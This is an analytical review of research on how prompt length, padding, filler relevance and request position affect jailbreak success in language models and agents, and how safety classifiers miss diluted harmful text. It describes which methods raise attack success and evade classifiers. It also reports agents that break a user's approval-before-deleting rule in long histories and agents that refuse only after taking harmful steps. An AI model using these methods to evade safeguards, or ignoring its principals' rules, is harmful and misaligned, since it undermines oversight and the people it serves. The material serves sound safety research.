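L₀ is the starting value, which safety training lowers. Each harmful shot adds α on average, and each safe shot subtracts β. (This α is unrelated to the exponent in Anthropic's power law.) The formula has no separate term for the number of tokens. Adding shots raises the chance of a harmful answer only if r is greater than β / (α + β). Below that proportion, a longer prompt should be safer.

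The measurements suggest that prompts with two harmful and six safe shots are near this threshold, because their success rate was within six points of the rate with no shots for every model and attack type. If they are at the threshold, then β / (α + β) is about a quarter, so one harmful shot offsets about three safe ones.

Using harmful examples from more topics also raised the success rate. With eight harmful shots in the text attack, success on GPT-5.4 rose from 26% when all the shots came from one category to 42% when they came from eight. The number of shots again stayed the same, and the result agrees with Anthropic's finding about varied examples.

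The prompts had at most 12 shots, so the results may not extend to prompts with hundreds. The researchers had also altered the harmful shots and the final requests to make the attacks stronger, which may be why success was well above zero even without shots. The safe shots encourage safe behaviour, so they are a poor substitute for neutral filler, and their effect is little evidence for or against the weak length explanation.

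The reported standard deviations are also odd. In 16 of the 21 combinations, the value for two harmful and six safe shots matches the value for no shots to two decimal places. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce so many matches. The broad trend may well be right, but other researchers need to confirm it.

### Which versions of the explanations survive

The strong length explanation fails on several of these models. Repeating a harmful shot made Gemini 1.5 Pro less likely to comply, and Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled at most 5% of requests when its context window was full, regardless of what text filled it. Defenders of the explanation could reply that longer prompts would work, but unless they specify how long, no result could count against it.

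A limited version of the weak form holds. On some models, neutral or meaningless text makes a hostile instruction much more effective at certain lengths. The gain can disappear as the prompt grows further, so developers cannot assume the longest prompt is the most dangerous. The large jump near 128,000 tokens should be tested on models with different context window sizes, using a judge that checks whether the answers are useful.

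The simplest semantic explanation is that harmful examples teach the model to comply. This fits the results for Claude 2.0, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the models in the study by Zhang and colleagues. It does not fit the tuned Llama 3.1 70B, which complied far more often after eight harmless examples than after eight harmful ones. A broader version, in which an example's effect also depends on how the model was trained, could explain both results. But it is useful only if it predicts in advance which examples will raise jailbreak success on a given model, and no one could have predicted from these studies that essays and meaningless prose would have opposite effects on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

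## Filler text: relevance, coherence and position

In the many-shot experiments, essays and meaningless text sometimes strengthened a prompt that already contained a role-play jailbreak. The strong length explanation predicts that filler will also get a model to comply with a plain harmful request. Three studies from 2025 tested long fillers with plain requests. Their results differ on which filler is dangerous and where in the prompt the request does the most harm, partly because the studies measured different things.

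### Padding for AI agents

Hadeliya and colleagues used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives AI agents multi-step harmful tasks in categories such as fraud and disinformation. The agents' tools are simulated, so nothing an agent does affects the real world. A rubric scores each task from 0 to 1 by how much of it the agent completes, and a second model judges whether the agent refused. The researchers also ran harmless tasks in the same way.

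The public test set has 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. For the main tests, the researchers chose the easiest wording, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to use. They wanted the padding to limit the models, rather than the difficulty of the task.

The padding ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens, and reached 800,000 in one case. It consisted of random tokens, passages of fiction, reference text related to the category of harm, or descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. Each kind went either before or after the task. The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task.

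| Model | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Halved on harmless tasks, fell to a third on harmful ones |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero on harmless tasks |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit | Fell 10 points on harmless tasks, rose and then fell back on harmful ones |
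| GPT-5 | 400,000 | High at every length | Low on harmful tasks at every length |

The paper is inconsistent about some of these figures. According to the abstract, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the text describes it as "half as high" as the initial 80%, which would be about 40%. In one passage GPT-4.1-nano's refusals start to rise after 10,000 tokens, and in another after 50,000. The paper also reports a result for DeepSeek-V3.1 at 200,000 tokens, which is more than the context window it lists for that model. The direction of each change is consistent throughout, but its exact size is uncertain.

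GPT-5's refusal rate is not quite comparable with the others. It often responded to a harmful task by offering a harmless alternative, which the usual judge missed, so the researchers used a stronger judge that had stricter instructions. GPT-5's refusals did not decrease with up to 150,000 tokens of padding, the most the researchers could use with this model. This is evidence against the strong length explanation for GPT-5, but its scores on harmful tasks were so low from the start that the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

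### Refusal and ability

Grok 4 Fast's score on harmful tasks did not rise as its refusals fell. The score stayed near its starting level up to about 50,000 tokens. Between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, the model's scores on harmful and harmless tasks both dropped sharply. At 200,000 tokens, where it refused least, the model could not complete harmless tasks either.

GPT-4.1-nano refused more often as the padding grew, but that doesn't show that it got better at recognising harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. The model refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its performance kept getting worse.

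Models can also refuse harmless questions. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, an unreviewed single-author preprint, Eliav (2026) asked models harmless factual questions about an invented world, which the prompt described in up to 512,000 tokens. Near a model's length limit, refusals rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%. The models almost never made up an answer or agreed with a false premise. A safety benchmark that counted such refusals as safe behaviour would be measuring something other than safety. The late jump in DeepSeek-V3.1's refusals, close to its maximum length, may be of the same kind.

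In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), researchers gave models harmful material as part of a harmless task, and lengthened the material while hardly changing its meaning. Length had a weak effect on most of the models. Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, all older models, gave slightly fewer harmful responses as the material grew longer. The researchers read the answers and found that these models were confused rather than refusing; some asked the user to stop repeating the material. Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave many more harmful responses, but only when the input approached the maximum length.

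An agent can also refuse too late. Hadeliya and colleagues found that in a small share of cases the agent used at least one tool before refusing, for example to run a search that the harmful task required. The judge recorded a refusal, but the completed steps still earned credit under the rubric. Delayed refusals made up a larger share of all refusals in long contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

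DeepSeek-V3.1 is the only one of the four agents whose score on harmful tasks rose with random padding. The score rose between zero and 50,000 tokens, and the researchers think a slight fall in refusals could explain this. The rise supports the strong length explanation only weakly, because the score later returned to about where it began.

### Coherent and incoherent padding

GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks depended on the kind of padding. It was highest with fiction, followed by related reference text, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. If related text weakened the model's safeguards, the reference text should have produced a higher score than the fiction.

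But these scores combine willingness and ability, and fiction may have interfered least with the agent's work. The other tasks used as padding probably interfered most because they competed with the real one, so they were not neutral filler. To avoid giving the agents hints, Hadeliya and colleagues used related text about a general category, such as disinformation, rather than about the particular task. With 44 tasks, small differences between kinds of padding could be due to chance.

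The kind of padding made little difference for Grok 4 Fast. It refused so often that its scores barely changed at shorter lengths, and they converged past 50,000 tokens.

### Documents on the subject of the request

Lu and colleagues tested chat models, which only have to write an answer. Their LongSafety benchmark has 1,543 harmful instructions, each paired with one or more documents on the same subject. The documents average 5,424 words, far shorter than the longest padding used in the agent tests. Of the 16 models tested, mostly from 2024, 14 gave safe answers in fewer than 55% of cases. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Haiku at 77.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 76.8%. Mistral 7B had the lowest rate, 12.3%.

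Every model was safer when it received the instruction alone. The difference ranged from 12.2 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 60.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. The scoring rule accounts for some of this difference, because a model had to answer safely twice when there was a document, once with the instruction before it and once with the instruction after it, but only once when there was no document.

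Suppose a model answers the instruction alone safely at rate p, and adding the document doesn't change that rate in either order. If the two answers were independent, both would be safe with probability p². If they were always both safe or both unsafe, that probability would be p. A document with no effect should therefore produce two safe answers at a rate between p² and p.

| Model | Instruction alone (p) | p² | Measured with document |
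|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7% | 20.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.6% | 58.7% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 13.4% |

The rule could explain nearly all of the fall for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mixtral, but only if each model's two answers were independent, which is unlikely when both respond to the same instruction. It cannot explain the fall for Qwen 2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a related document clearly made those models less safe.

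Safety also varied with the type of task. The average safety rate across all the models was 46.3% for answering questions but below 30% for generating text, brainstorming, summarising and rewriting. The documents were about equally long for all of these tasks, so length cannot explain the gap.

Lu and colleagues tested relevance on 400 instructions, using related documents, unrelated documents or random words of the same length as filler. All four models tested, two from the GPT-4o series and two from the Llama 3.1 series, were least safe with the related documents. Unrelated documents and random words had similar effects, so whether the filler made sense seems to have mattered less than whether it was about the subject of the request. The differences between the three kinds of filler were relatively small for the Llama models and larger for the GPT-4o models.

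This pattern fits LongSafety's separate test of length, in which GPT-4o's safety dropped with the first 500 words, while the Llama models' safety kept falling as the text grew longer. Llama 3.1 thus appears to respond more to the amount of text, and GPT-4o more to its subject. However, the unrelated documents came from other parts of the benchmark, so a document irrelevant to one harmful instruction was still about some other kind of harm.

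Related documents can work without supplying the harmful information. Lu and colleagues describe two cases in which a model refused an instruction without the document but, with it, listed harmful methods that the document never mentioned. The researchers suggest that reading about a subject activates the model's existing knowledge of it. That would be an effect of meaning, but two cases are too few to establish it.

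### Related text in the haystack study

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) added benign text on the same subject to 80 harmful requests. It measured success with a trained classifier and identified refusals with a list of stock phrases.

| Model | Success without added text | Success with long related text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
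| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% |

The rise on Llama 3.1 8B is too large to be due to chance. The changes for Gemini and Mistral are only about five and three requests out of 80, so they may be due to chance.

Mistral refused less often as the text grew longer, but it did not fulfil more requests. The researchers conclude that the added text weakened both its safeguards and its ability.

The same paper found that its related text succeeded more often than many-shot prompts on every model except Gemini, where the many-shot prompts succeeded 50% of the time. On Mistral, many-shot prompts succeeded only 12.5% of the time, far less often than the plain requests. Explicitly hostile content is evidently not always more effective than benign content.

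Related text raised jailbreak success on two of the four models, and more of it raised success further. This conclusion fits the evidence better than the researchers' broader one, that context length itself is a primary driver of the loss of safety even when the context is benign. If length itself were the main cause, related and unrelated text should have had similar effects, but in the researchers' own test of relevance on Llama 3.1 8B, unrelated text had much less effect.

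In the test of relevance, the unrelated filler was HTML, while the related filler was ordinary prose. The two therefore differed in format as well as subject, and either difference could have caused the result.

*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the format of added text can matter a great deal. It measures how well a model's internal state separates harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.927 on plain requests and 0.916 with benign text added. The score fell to 0.740 when the added text was instead agent material of about the same length, including tool descriptions in a structured, code-like format. Rewriting those descriptions as plain text with the same meaning raised the score to 0.885. Keeping the structure but replacing the words with invented ones changed the score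 little, to 0.776.

This experiment measured a model's internal state, not its answers, so it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed. The result is still a problem for both explanations, because neither length nor the meaning of the added words mattered much. The semantic explanation can account for this only if "meaning" includes what a format suggests to the model, for example that it should now use a tool. Pan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that training on tool use repeatedly pairs such formats with taking action.

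### Position of the request

The haystack study also moved the request within prompts of about 20,000 tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, success fell steadily as the request moved from the start of the prompt to the end. On Qwen 2.5 7B, success was also highest with the request at the start, but lowest with it near the middle. Qwen rarely refused requests placed there, apparently because it often overlooked them. Total length and harmful share were the same in all these prompts, so neither can explain the differences.

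In LongSafety, Lu and colleagues describe two similar cases, one with Claude 3.5 Haiku and one with Llama 3.1 70B. In each, the model gave an unsafe answer when the instruction came before the document and a safe one when it came after.

Hadeliya and colleagues found the reverse for agents. The ability of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast to carry out harmful tasks declined more slowly when the padding came first, which put the task near the end. The agents could therefore do the most harm when the task was in the position that was safest in the haystack study.

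The results are compatible if the request's position affects both the model's willingness to comply and its ability to do so. The haystack researchers suggest that safety training mostly shows refusals immediately after a request, so a request followed by thousands of tokens of other text is unfamiliar to the model. The model would then be less likely to refuse when the request comes first. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble following instructions across a very long gap. That would make it less likely to complete a task requested at the start, particularly one with many steps. The example below uses invented numbers.

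| Task | Position of request | Complies | Able to finish if it complies | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Start | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| Answer a question | End | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Complete an agent task | Start | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Complete an agent task | End | 40% | 80% | 32% |

Moving the request affects compliance the same way in both tasks but changes success in opposite directions. This reversal requires a large loss of ability, which not every agent will show. In the haystack study, a web-browsing agent based on GPT-4o also carried out more harmful requests when they came first.

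### Why the studies disagree

The findings differ most on unrelated text. It had little effect in the haystack study, but *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* reports that meaningless prose raised the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 70B to 95%, while essays of the same length reached only 15%.

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because the many-shot prompts began with a role-play jailbreak, while the haystack study used plain requests. Meaningless text might strengthen a hostile instruction without getting a plain request past the safeguards, as the weak length explanation predicts. The studies also used different sets of models. Llama 3.1 8B, which the haystack study used to test relevance, had an attack success rate near zero in the many-shot study when its context window was full, whatever text filled it.

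The measures of success also differ. The many-shot judge checked only for acceptance, while the haystack classifier required a harmful answer, so some of that 95% may be requests that were accepted but answered uselessly. A weak judge could inflate the figure, but it is harder to see why it would inflate it for meaningless prose and not for essays.

None of these reasons explains a second disagreement, which concerns a single model and plain requests. Relevance made a fairly small difference to Llama 3.1 8B in LongSafety but a large one in the haystack study. The choice of filler may explain this, because LongSafety compared prose with prose about another kind of harm, while the haystack study compared prose with HTML. Position could also contribute. If the model failed when the request came first, regardless of the document's subject, LongSafety's scoring rule would hide any effect of relevance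 when the request came last.

Differences between models are the best-supported reason, because they appear within single studies that kept the filler, position and judge the same. In LongSafety, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 responded differently to added length. In the haystack study, the same treatment more than doubled jailbreak success on Llama 3.1 8B but had no measurable effect on Mistral 7B. A general claim about filler would need an experiment that tests several models on the same requests with related prose, unrelated prose and unrelated code, at the start and at the end.

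### Newer models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have repeated the experiments of Hadeliya and colleagues on newer models. The closest test is a control condition in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir et al., 2026), which placed 100 explicit harmful requests at random points in the text of unrelated books and tested 15 models, mostly from 2025. The table shows the share of answers that did not fulfil the request.

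| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 55% |

Adding 64,000 tokens of coherent but unrelated text had little effect on most of the models. Six of the 15 fulfilled no requests at that length, which is hard to reconcile with the strong length explanation unless that explanation applies only to longer prompts.

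Gemini 3 Flash is a serious exception. It fulfilled none of the requests when no text was added and 45% of them when 64,000 tokens were added, a difference far larger than chance would produce. The strong length explanation predicts this result, but the weak length explanation and the semantic explanation do not, because the requests were plain and the added text was neutral. However, the added text also moved each request away from the end of the prompt and made it a smaller share of the prompt, so length may not be the cause.

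The high rates for the other models may overstate their safety, because a model that never found the harmful request would also count as safe. Fu and colleagues checked this for GPT-oss-20b by hiding harmless requests in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 95% with no added text to 75% with 64,000 tokens, while its safety rate on harmful requests stayed at 99% or above. Some of those safe results were probably failures to find the request.

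Realistic filler may be more of a problem than filler taken from books. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that accept images, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in or reading text. Tool output accumulates in the context between the request and the final answer. All 11 models refused harmful requests less often with tools. The rate of refusal failures, which is different from the attack success rate, rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4.

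The researchers then looked at requests that a model had refused without tools. When the model had tools, it failed to refuse more often the more of them it called. The researchers attribute this partly to the growing context, but they did not assign the number of tool calls at random. A model that is already working towards an answer may call more tools, so the failure to refuse could have led to the extra calls rather than resulted from them.

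Two further experiments by Takehi and colleagues are more informative. In the first, they replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image. Failures to refuse hardly changed, at 34.0% and 34.2% on average, so something other than the new information from zooming weakened the safeguards. In the second, they repeated the original request and image just before the final answer. This made the context longer, but failures fell by 7.6% on average. If added length were the main problem, failures should have increased. Placing the request near the end may have helped, or repeating it may simply have drawn more attention to it.

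## Harmful content that is diluted or scattered

Many companies use a safety classifier to check prompts and answers, in addition to relying on the model to refuse. A long prompt can then succeed because the classifier misses the harmful part, even if the model is as likely to refuse it as a short one. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that classifiers miss far more unsafe text in long inputs than in short ones. They attribute this to dilution rather than to length itself. Their measurements support a large role for dilution but also show a larger effect of length than that conclusion suggests.

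### Detection from 256 to 32,768 words

The researchers took about 15,200 short samples, labelled safe or unsafe, from 17 existing benchmarks of prompts and answers. In the main test, they put each sample inside neutral Wikipedia text, for a total length of 256 to 32,768 words. In the paired test, they repeated an unsafe sample until it reached the same length.

With neutral text, classifiers detected 76.04% of unsafe samples at 256 words and 25.10% at 32,768 words. With repetition, detection fell from 85.41% to 67.50%. (The researchers count 15 classifiers because two models have both a strict and a loose setting. The averages for neutral text match the 13 models with only the strict settings included.)

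The table shows results with neutral text for five of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Unsafe detected, 256 words | Unsafe detected, 4,096 words | Unsafe detected, 32,768 words | Safe text passed, 256 words | Safe text passed, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
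| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 92.1% | 85.0% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |

Part of the fall comes from unreadable output, which the researchers counted as wrong answers, rather than from mistakes about safety. At the longest length, four classifiers gave unreadable output in 6.5% to 39.7% of cases, and WildGuard was the worst affected.

The other 11 entries passed safe text more often at the longest length than at the shortest, so they had become less likely to flag text of any kind. That change would lower detection, but it does not explain the whole loss. Llama Guard 3's false alarms fell from about 8% to 2%. Under the standard model of the trade-off between false alarms and detection, a classifier whose false alarms fell that far only because its threshold rose would detect about 39% of unsafe text. Llama Guard 3 detected 14.5%, so it had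 also become worse at distinguishing safe text from unsafe.

Chen and colleagues point out that developers train and test classifiers almost entirely on short text. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes an exception, a classifier tested on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens.

### The harmful share

If a 500-word text contains 100 unsafe words, the harmful share is 20%. In a 20,000-word text, the same 100 words make up only 0.5%, and keeping the share at 20% would take 4,000 unsafe words. If dilution explains the loss of detection, a classifier should do about as well on the 20,000-word text with 4,000 unsafe words as on the 500-word text with 100. If length explains it, the classifier should do worse on the longer text.

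Chen and colleagues grouped their neutral-text samples by how much of the text was harmful. When the unsafe passage made up at least half of the text, classifiers detected 73.7% of unsafe prompts and 83.5% of unsafe answers. When it made up less than 0.5%, they detected 31.7% of the prompts and 33.6% of the answers. But the smallest shares occur in the longest texts, so the drop could be due to dilution, length or both.

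The repetition test is more useful because it removes dilution. Detection fell by 17.9 percentage points with repetition and by 50.9 with neutral text. By subtraction, dilution accounts for 33 points, about two thirds of the loss with neutral text. Length accounts for the remaining third, which is substantial and probably an underestimate, since every added copy gives the classifier more harmful evidence. The researchers suggest that limits on the context window and on how classifiers handle distant positions may explain the length effect.

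Their results on many-shot prompts also support length as an explanation. Six classifiers detected an average of 93.3% of these prompts at about 4,000 words and 39.4% at about 64,000. If the harmful examples count as harmful text, the harmful share of the prompt stays high at every length, so dilution cannot explain the 54-point fall. One of the six, YuFeng-XGuard, mostly failed to give a readable label because the examples disrupted its output, but a single classifier can account for at most 17 of those points. Dilution could explain the fall only if the classifiers judged the final request and treated the examples as background.

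Detection can also change while both prompt length and the share of harmful text stay the same. In prompts of 16,384 words, detection was 31 points higher on average when the unsafe passage was at the start or end than when it was further inside. At 256 words, the difference was 7 points. The kind of filler also mattered. At 32,768 words, the six classifiers detected 49.0% of unsafe passages when they were surrounded by code, but 27.3% of the same passages when they were surrounded by chat conversations.

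### From attention to the label

To explain the effect of dilution, the researchers looked inside six of the classifiers. A language model processes each token by drawing on other tokens in the text. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much it draws on each one, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers measured attention from the last token of the input, where the classifier chooses its label. They propose three steps:

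1. As neutral text is added, the unsafe passage gets less attention. Between 256 and 32,768 words, its total attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the classifier.
2. The classifier gives a score to each label. With less attention on the unsafe passage, the score for "unsafe" loses ground to the score for "safe". The average margin between them shrank in all six classifiers.
3. The classifier chooses the label with the higher score, so the label flips to "safe" once the margin falls below zero.

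The fall in attention is much smaller than the fall in harmful share, which is 128-fold for a passage of fixed length. The classifiers evidently give unsafe words more weight than neutral ones. If each unsafe word gets s times the weight of a neutral word, and the text has h unsafe and f neutral words, then:

attention to the unsafe passage = sh / (sh + f)

This ignores the attention that goes to the classifier's own instructions. Suppose s is 100, an invented value. If a text of 500 words contains 100 unsafe words, those words get 10,000/10,400 of the attention, or 96%. In a text of 20,000 words, they get 10,000/29,900, or 33%. Attention to the unsafe words falls only about threefold even though their share of the text falls 40-fold.

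Whether this changes the label depends on the original margin. If the margin falls by 3, a passage that started at 5 is still labelled unsafe, but one that started at 2 ends at −1 and is labelled safe. Borderline passages should therefore be the first to be mislabelled as safe.

With repeated passages, attention to unsafe text was higher at 32,768 words than at 256, and the margin stayed the same or grew slightly for most of the six classifiers. The researchers describe this as no dilution and no drop in detection. Yet their average for repeated passages fell by 18 points. Either it fell much less for these six classifiers, or the fall had a cause that the researchers' account of attention does not cover.

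### What the partial correlations establish

Attention, margin and detection could all fall with length without affecting one another. To check this, Chen and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after removing the linear trend of each with a third, in this case the logarithm of length. They used 48 averages, one for each of the six classifiers at each of eight lengths.

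| Relation | Correlation | After controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and detection | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and detection | 0.73 | 0.56 |

These figures fit the proposed chain. If attention affected detection only through the margin, and the relations were linear, the correlation between attention and detection should equal the product of the other two correlations. That product is 0.65 × 0.83, or 0.54, close to the measured 0.56.

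The correlations show that the three quantities move together for reasons beyond a shared trend with length. They do not show that one causes another, and the researchers claim only that the results are consistent with the chain. Margin and detection are also linked almost by definition, because the sign of the margin determines the label.

Controlling for length also does not remove lasting differences between classifiers. A better-trained classifier might attend more to unsafe text and also detect more of it at every length, even if neither caused the other. If the 48 averages were independent, the 95% interval around 0.56 would run from about 0.33 to 0.73. But they come from only six classifiers, three of them built on the same Llama model, so the real uncertainty is larger.

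### Changing what the classifier can see

The researchers then intervened directly. Using unsafe texts of 8,192 to 32,768 words, they hid parts of the input from the six classifiers.

| Visible text | Labelled unsafe |
|---|---|
| The whole text | 47.8% |
| Only the unsafe passage | 70.2% |
| An equal amount of random filler | 24.0% |

The last two versions were equally short, so length cannot explain the 46-point difference between them. Shortening the text helped only when the remaining text was the unsafe passage.

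This is good evidence against a defence that cuts long prompts without regard to content, but it is weaker evidence about why detection falls. The version with only filler had no unsafe text left to detect, so its 24.0% is closer to a false-alarm rate. The version with only the unsafe passage was both shorter and undiluted, and either change could have produced the gain. The repetition test therefore remains the better comparison of dilution and length. (The 47.8% is also higher than the main results imply for these classifiers at these lengths, which is roughly 40% at most. The two tests may have read the labels differently.)

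A second intervention increased the model's attention to the unsafe passage. A model computes attention in many parallel units called heads, and the researchers changed only the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured such passages. Doubling the attention in these heads raised detection by 1.5 points, and multiplying it by eight raised detection by 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Since the text's length, wording and harmful share all stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence that attention plays a causal role, although the 6.4-point gain is small compared with the total loss in detection.

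### Classifiers that read added documents

Dilution also happens in ordinary use, because many AI systems look up documents related to a user's question and add them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on five classifiers by adding five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests. On average, the passages changed the label in 10.9% of cases, and 72% of those changes made a correct label wrong.

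A single passage caused most of the increase in errors, and raising the number to ten added little for most of the classifiers. She and her colleagues conclude that raw length is unlikely to be the main cause. Their result is partly compatible with dilution. If a request has 20 words and each passage has 180, one passage reduces the harmful share from 100% to 10%, and ten reduce it to 1.1%. The first passage accounts for most of the drop in percentage points, but the share still falls ninefold after that, so a simple dilution account would predict more errors than most of these classifiers made.

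The two studies also disagree about the effect of related filler, though both found only small differences. Chen et al. found detection about 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was related to the unsafe passage. She et al. found that related passages tended to disturb the labels slightly more than random ones did, although the direction varied between classifiers.

### From classifiers to a model's own behaviour

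A classifier assigns one label to a whole text, while a chat model generates a response to it. A chat model may therefore still refuse harmful requests in a text that a classifier fails to flag. For instance, most of the models that Fu and colleagues tested rarely fulfilled explicit harmful requests hidden in book text, even though the requests made up far less than 1% of the text.

A model's safety rules can be diluted too. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied AI agents whose user had set a rule earlier in the conversation, such as getting the user's approval before deleting any email. The user was not hostile, and the later conversation was harmless. They compared short and long conversation histories, and either restated the rule with the final task or left it in the history. The table shows how often the agent completed the task but broke the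 rule.

| Model | Short, restated | Short, not restated | Long, restated | Long, not restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.5's violations rose only when the rule appeared in a long history and was not restated. Length alone does not easily explain this, because a long history did not increase violations when the rule was restated. The cause could be dilution or the distance between the rule and the task, since restating the rule changes both. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with a long history even when the rule was restated, so length may affect that model more directly.

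These agents were not facing a jailbreak, and the researchers say only that a growing context may have caused the violations. No one has yet shown that the way attention affects a classifier's label also explains why chat models fail to refuse.

### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

A diluted prompt contains a passage that is harmful by itself. A harmful aim can also be scattered, so that no part of the prompt states it and the model has to infer it from several fragments. The harmful share of the prompt is then hard to define, because it could include all the fragments or none of them. In an independent check of 300 such cases, 161 had at least one fragment with some sign of harm, and the rest had none.

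Fu and colleagues tested 15 models on 100 harmful aims, each of which was stated in one version of the prompt and had to be inferred in the other. Both versions were tested with no added text and in contexts of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. The researchers first posted the study in February 2026 as *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?*, and the figures here come from the later version. They counted an answer as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest of five harm scores, so some answers counted as safe contained prohibited material.

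| Safe answers, average of 15 models | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim stated | 99.9% | 95.9% | 94.5% |
| Aim inferred | 55.6% | 43.2% | 41.9% |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | 44.4 (40.4 to 48.4) | 52.6 (49.2 to 56.0) | 52.6 (49.2 to 56.1) |

Most of the loss in safety appeared before any text was added. Having to infer the aim lowered safety by 44 points. Adding text up to 64,000 tokens lowered it by another 14, with nearly all of that drop occurring by 16,000 tokens. The researchers caution that their intervals do not prove that the gap widens with length, though the first interval does not overlap the other two.

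Added length is more dangerous for inferred aims when measured in percentage points, but for stated aims when measured in odds. Adding 64,000 tokens raised the rate of unsafe answers by 14 percentage points when the aim was inferred and by 5 when it was stated. It multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by about 1.7 for inferred aims and by more than 50 for stated ones. The second ratio is so large because the models almost never failed on stated aims without added text, and it is very imprecise because that baseline is only one or two unsafe answers in 1,500.

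The average also hides large differences between models. The next table gives the share of safe answers for inferred aims only.

| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 5% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 22% |

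Twelve of the 15 models were less safe at 64,000 tokens than with no added text. Qwen3-Next and Gemini 2.5 Flash became safer, and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. GPT-5.2 was least safe at the middle length. A larger test with 520 aims confirmed the decline for three open models, whose average safety on inferred aims fell from 80.6% to 47.3%. All three had also become less safe in the main test, so the larger test provides little evidence about the exceptions.

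The failures do not seem to come from trouble understanding the prompt. Fu and colleagues gave three models harmless aims in the same scattered form, and the models inferred them correctly at least 95% of the time at every length. GPT-oss-120b's safety on harmful aims fell by more than half over the same lengths. If the added text had only made the aim harder to infer, the model's answers should have become safer.

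Letting a model reason for longer before answering reduced the effect of prompt length. GPT-oss-120b's safety on inferred aims fell from 72% without added text to 12% at 64,000 tokens with low reasoning effort, and from 92% to 63% with high effort. In the written reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens, the researchers found that the model pieced the aim together but did not identify it as harmful in 72.7% of cases with low effort and 13.0% with high effort.

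These results fit poorly with a strict semantic explanation, which predicts that two prompts with the same aim succeed about equally often. The stated and inferred prompts contain different text, so the 44-point gap between them is not purely an effect of inference. But the semantic explanation can cover the gap only if "what the prompt conveys" includes whether the model recognises the aim as harmful, and that recognition can change with context length and with how long the model reasons.

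## Where defences should act

The weak correlations between prompt length and jailbreak success do not show that limiting length would fail to prevent jailbreaks, or that defences should judge what a prompt means. Neither conclusion would follow even if length did not predict which jailbreaks succeed, and a correlation near zero does not establish that, because it can hide effects that cancel out.

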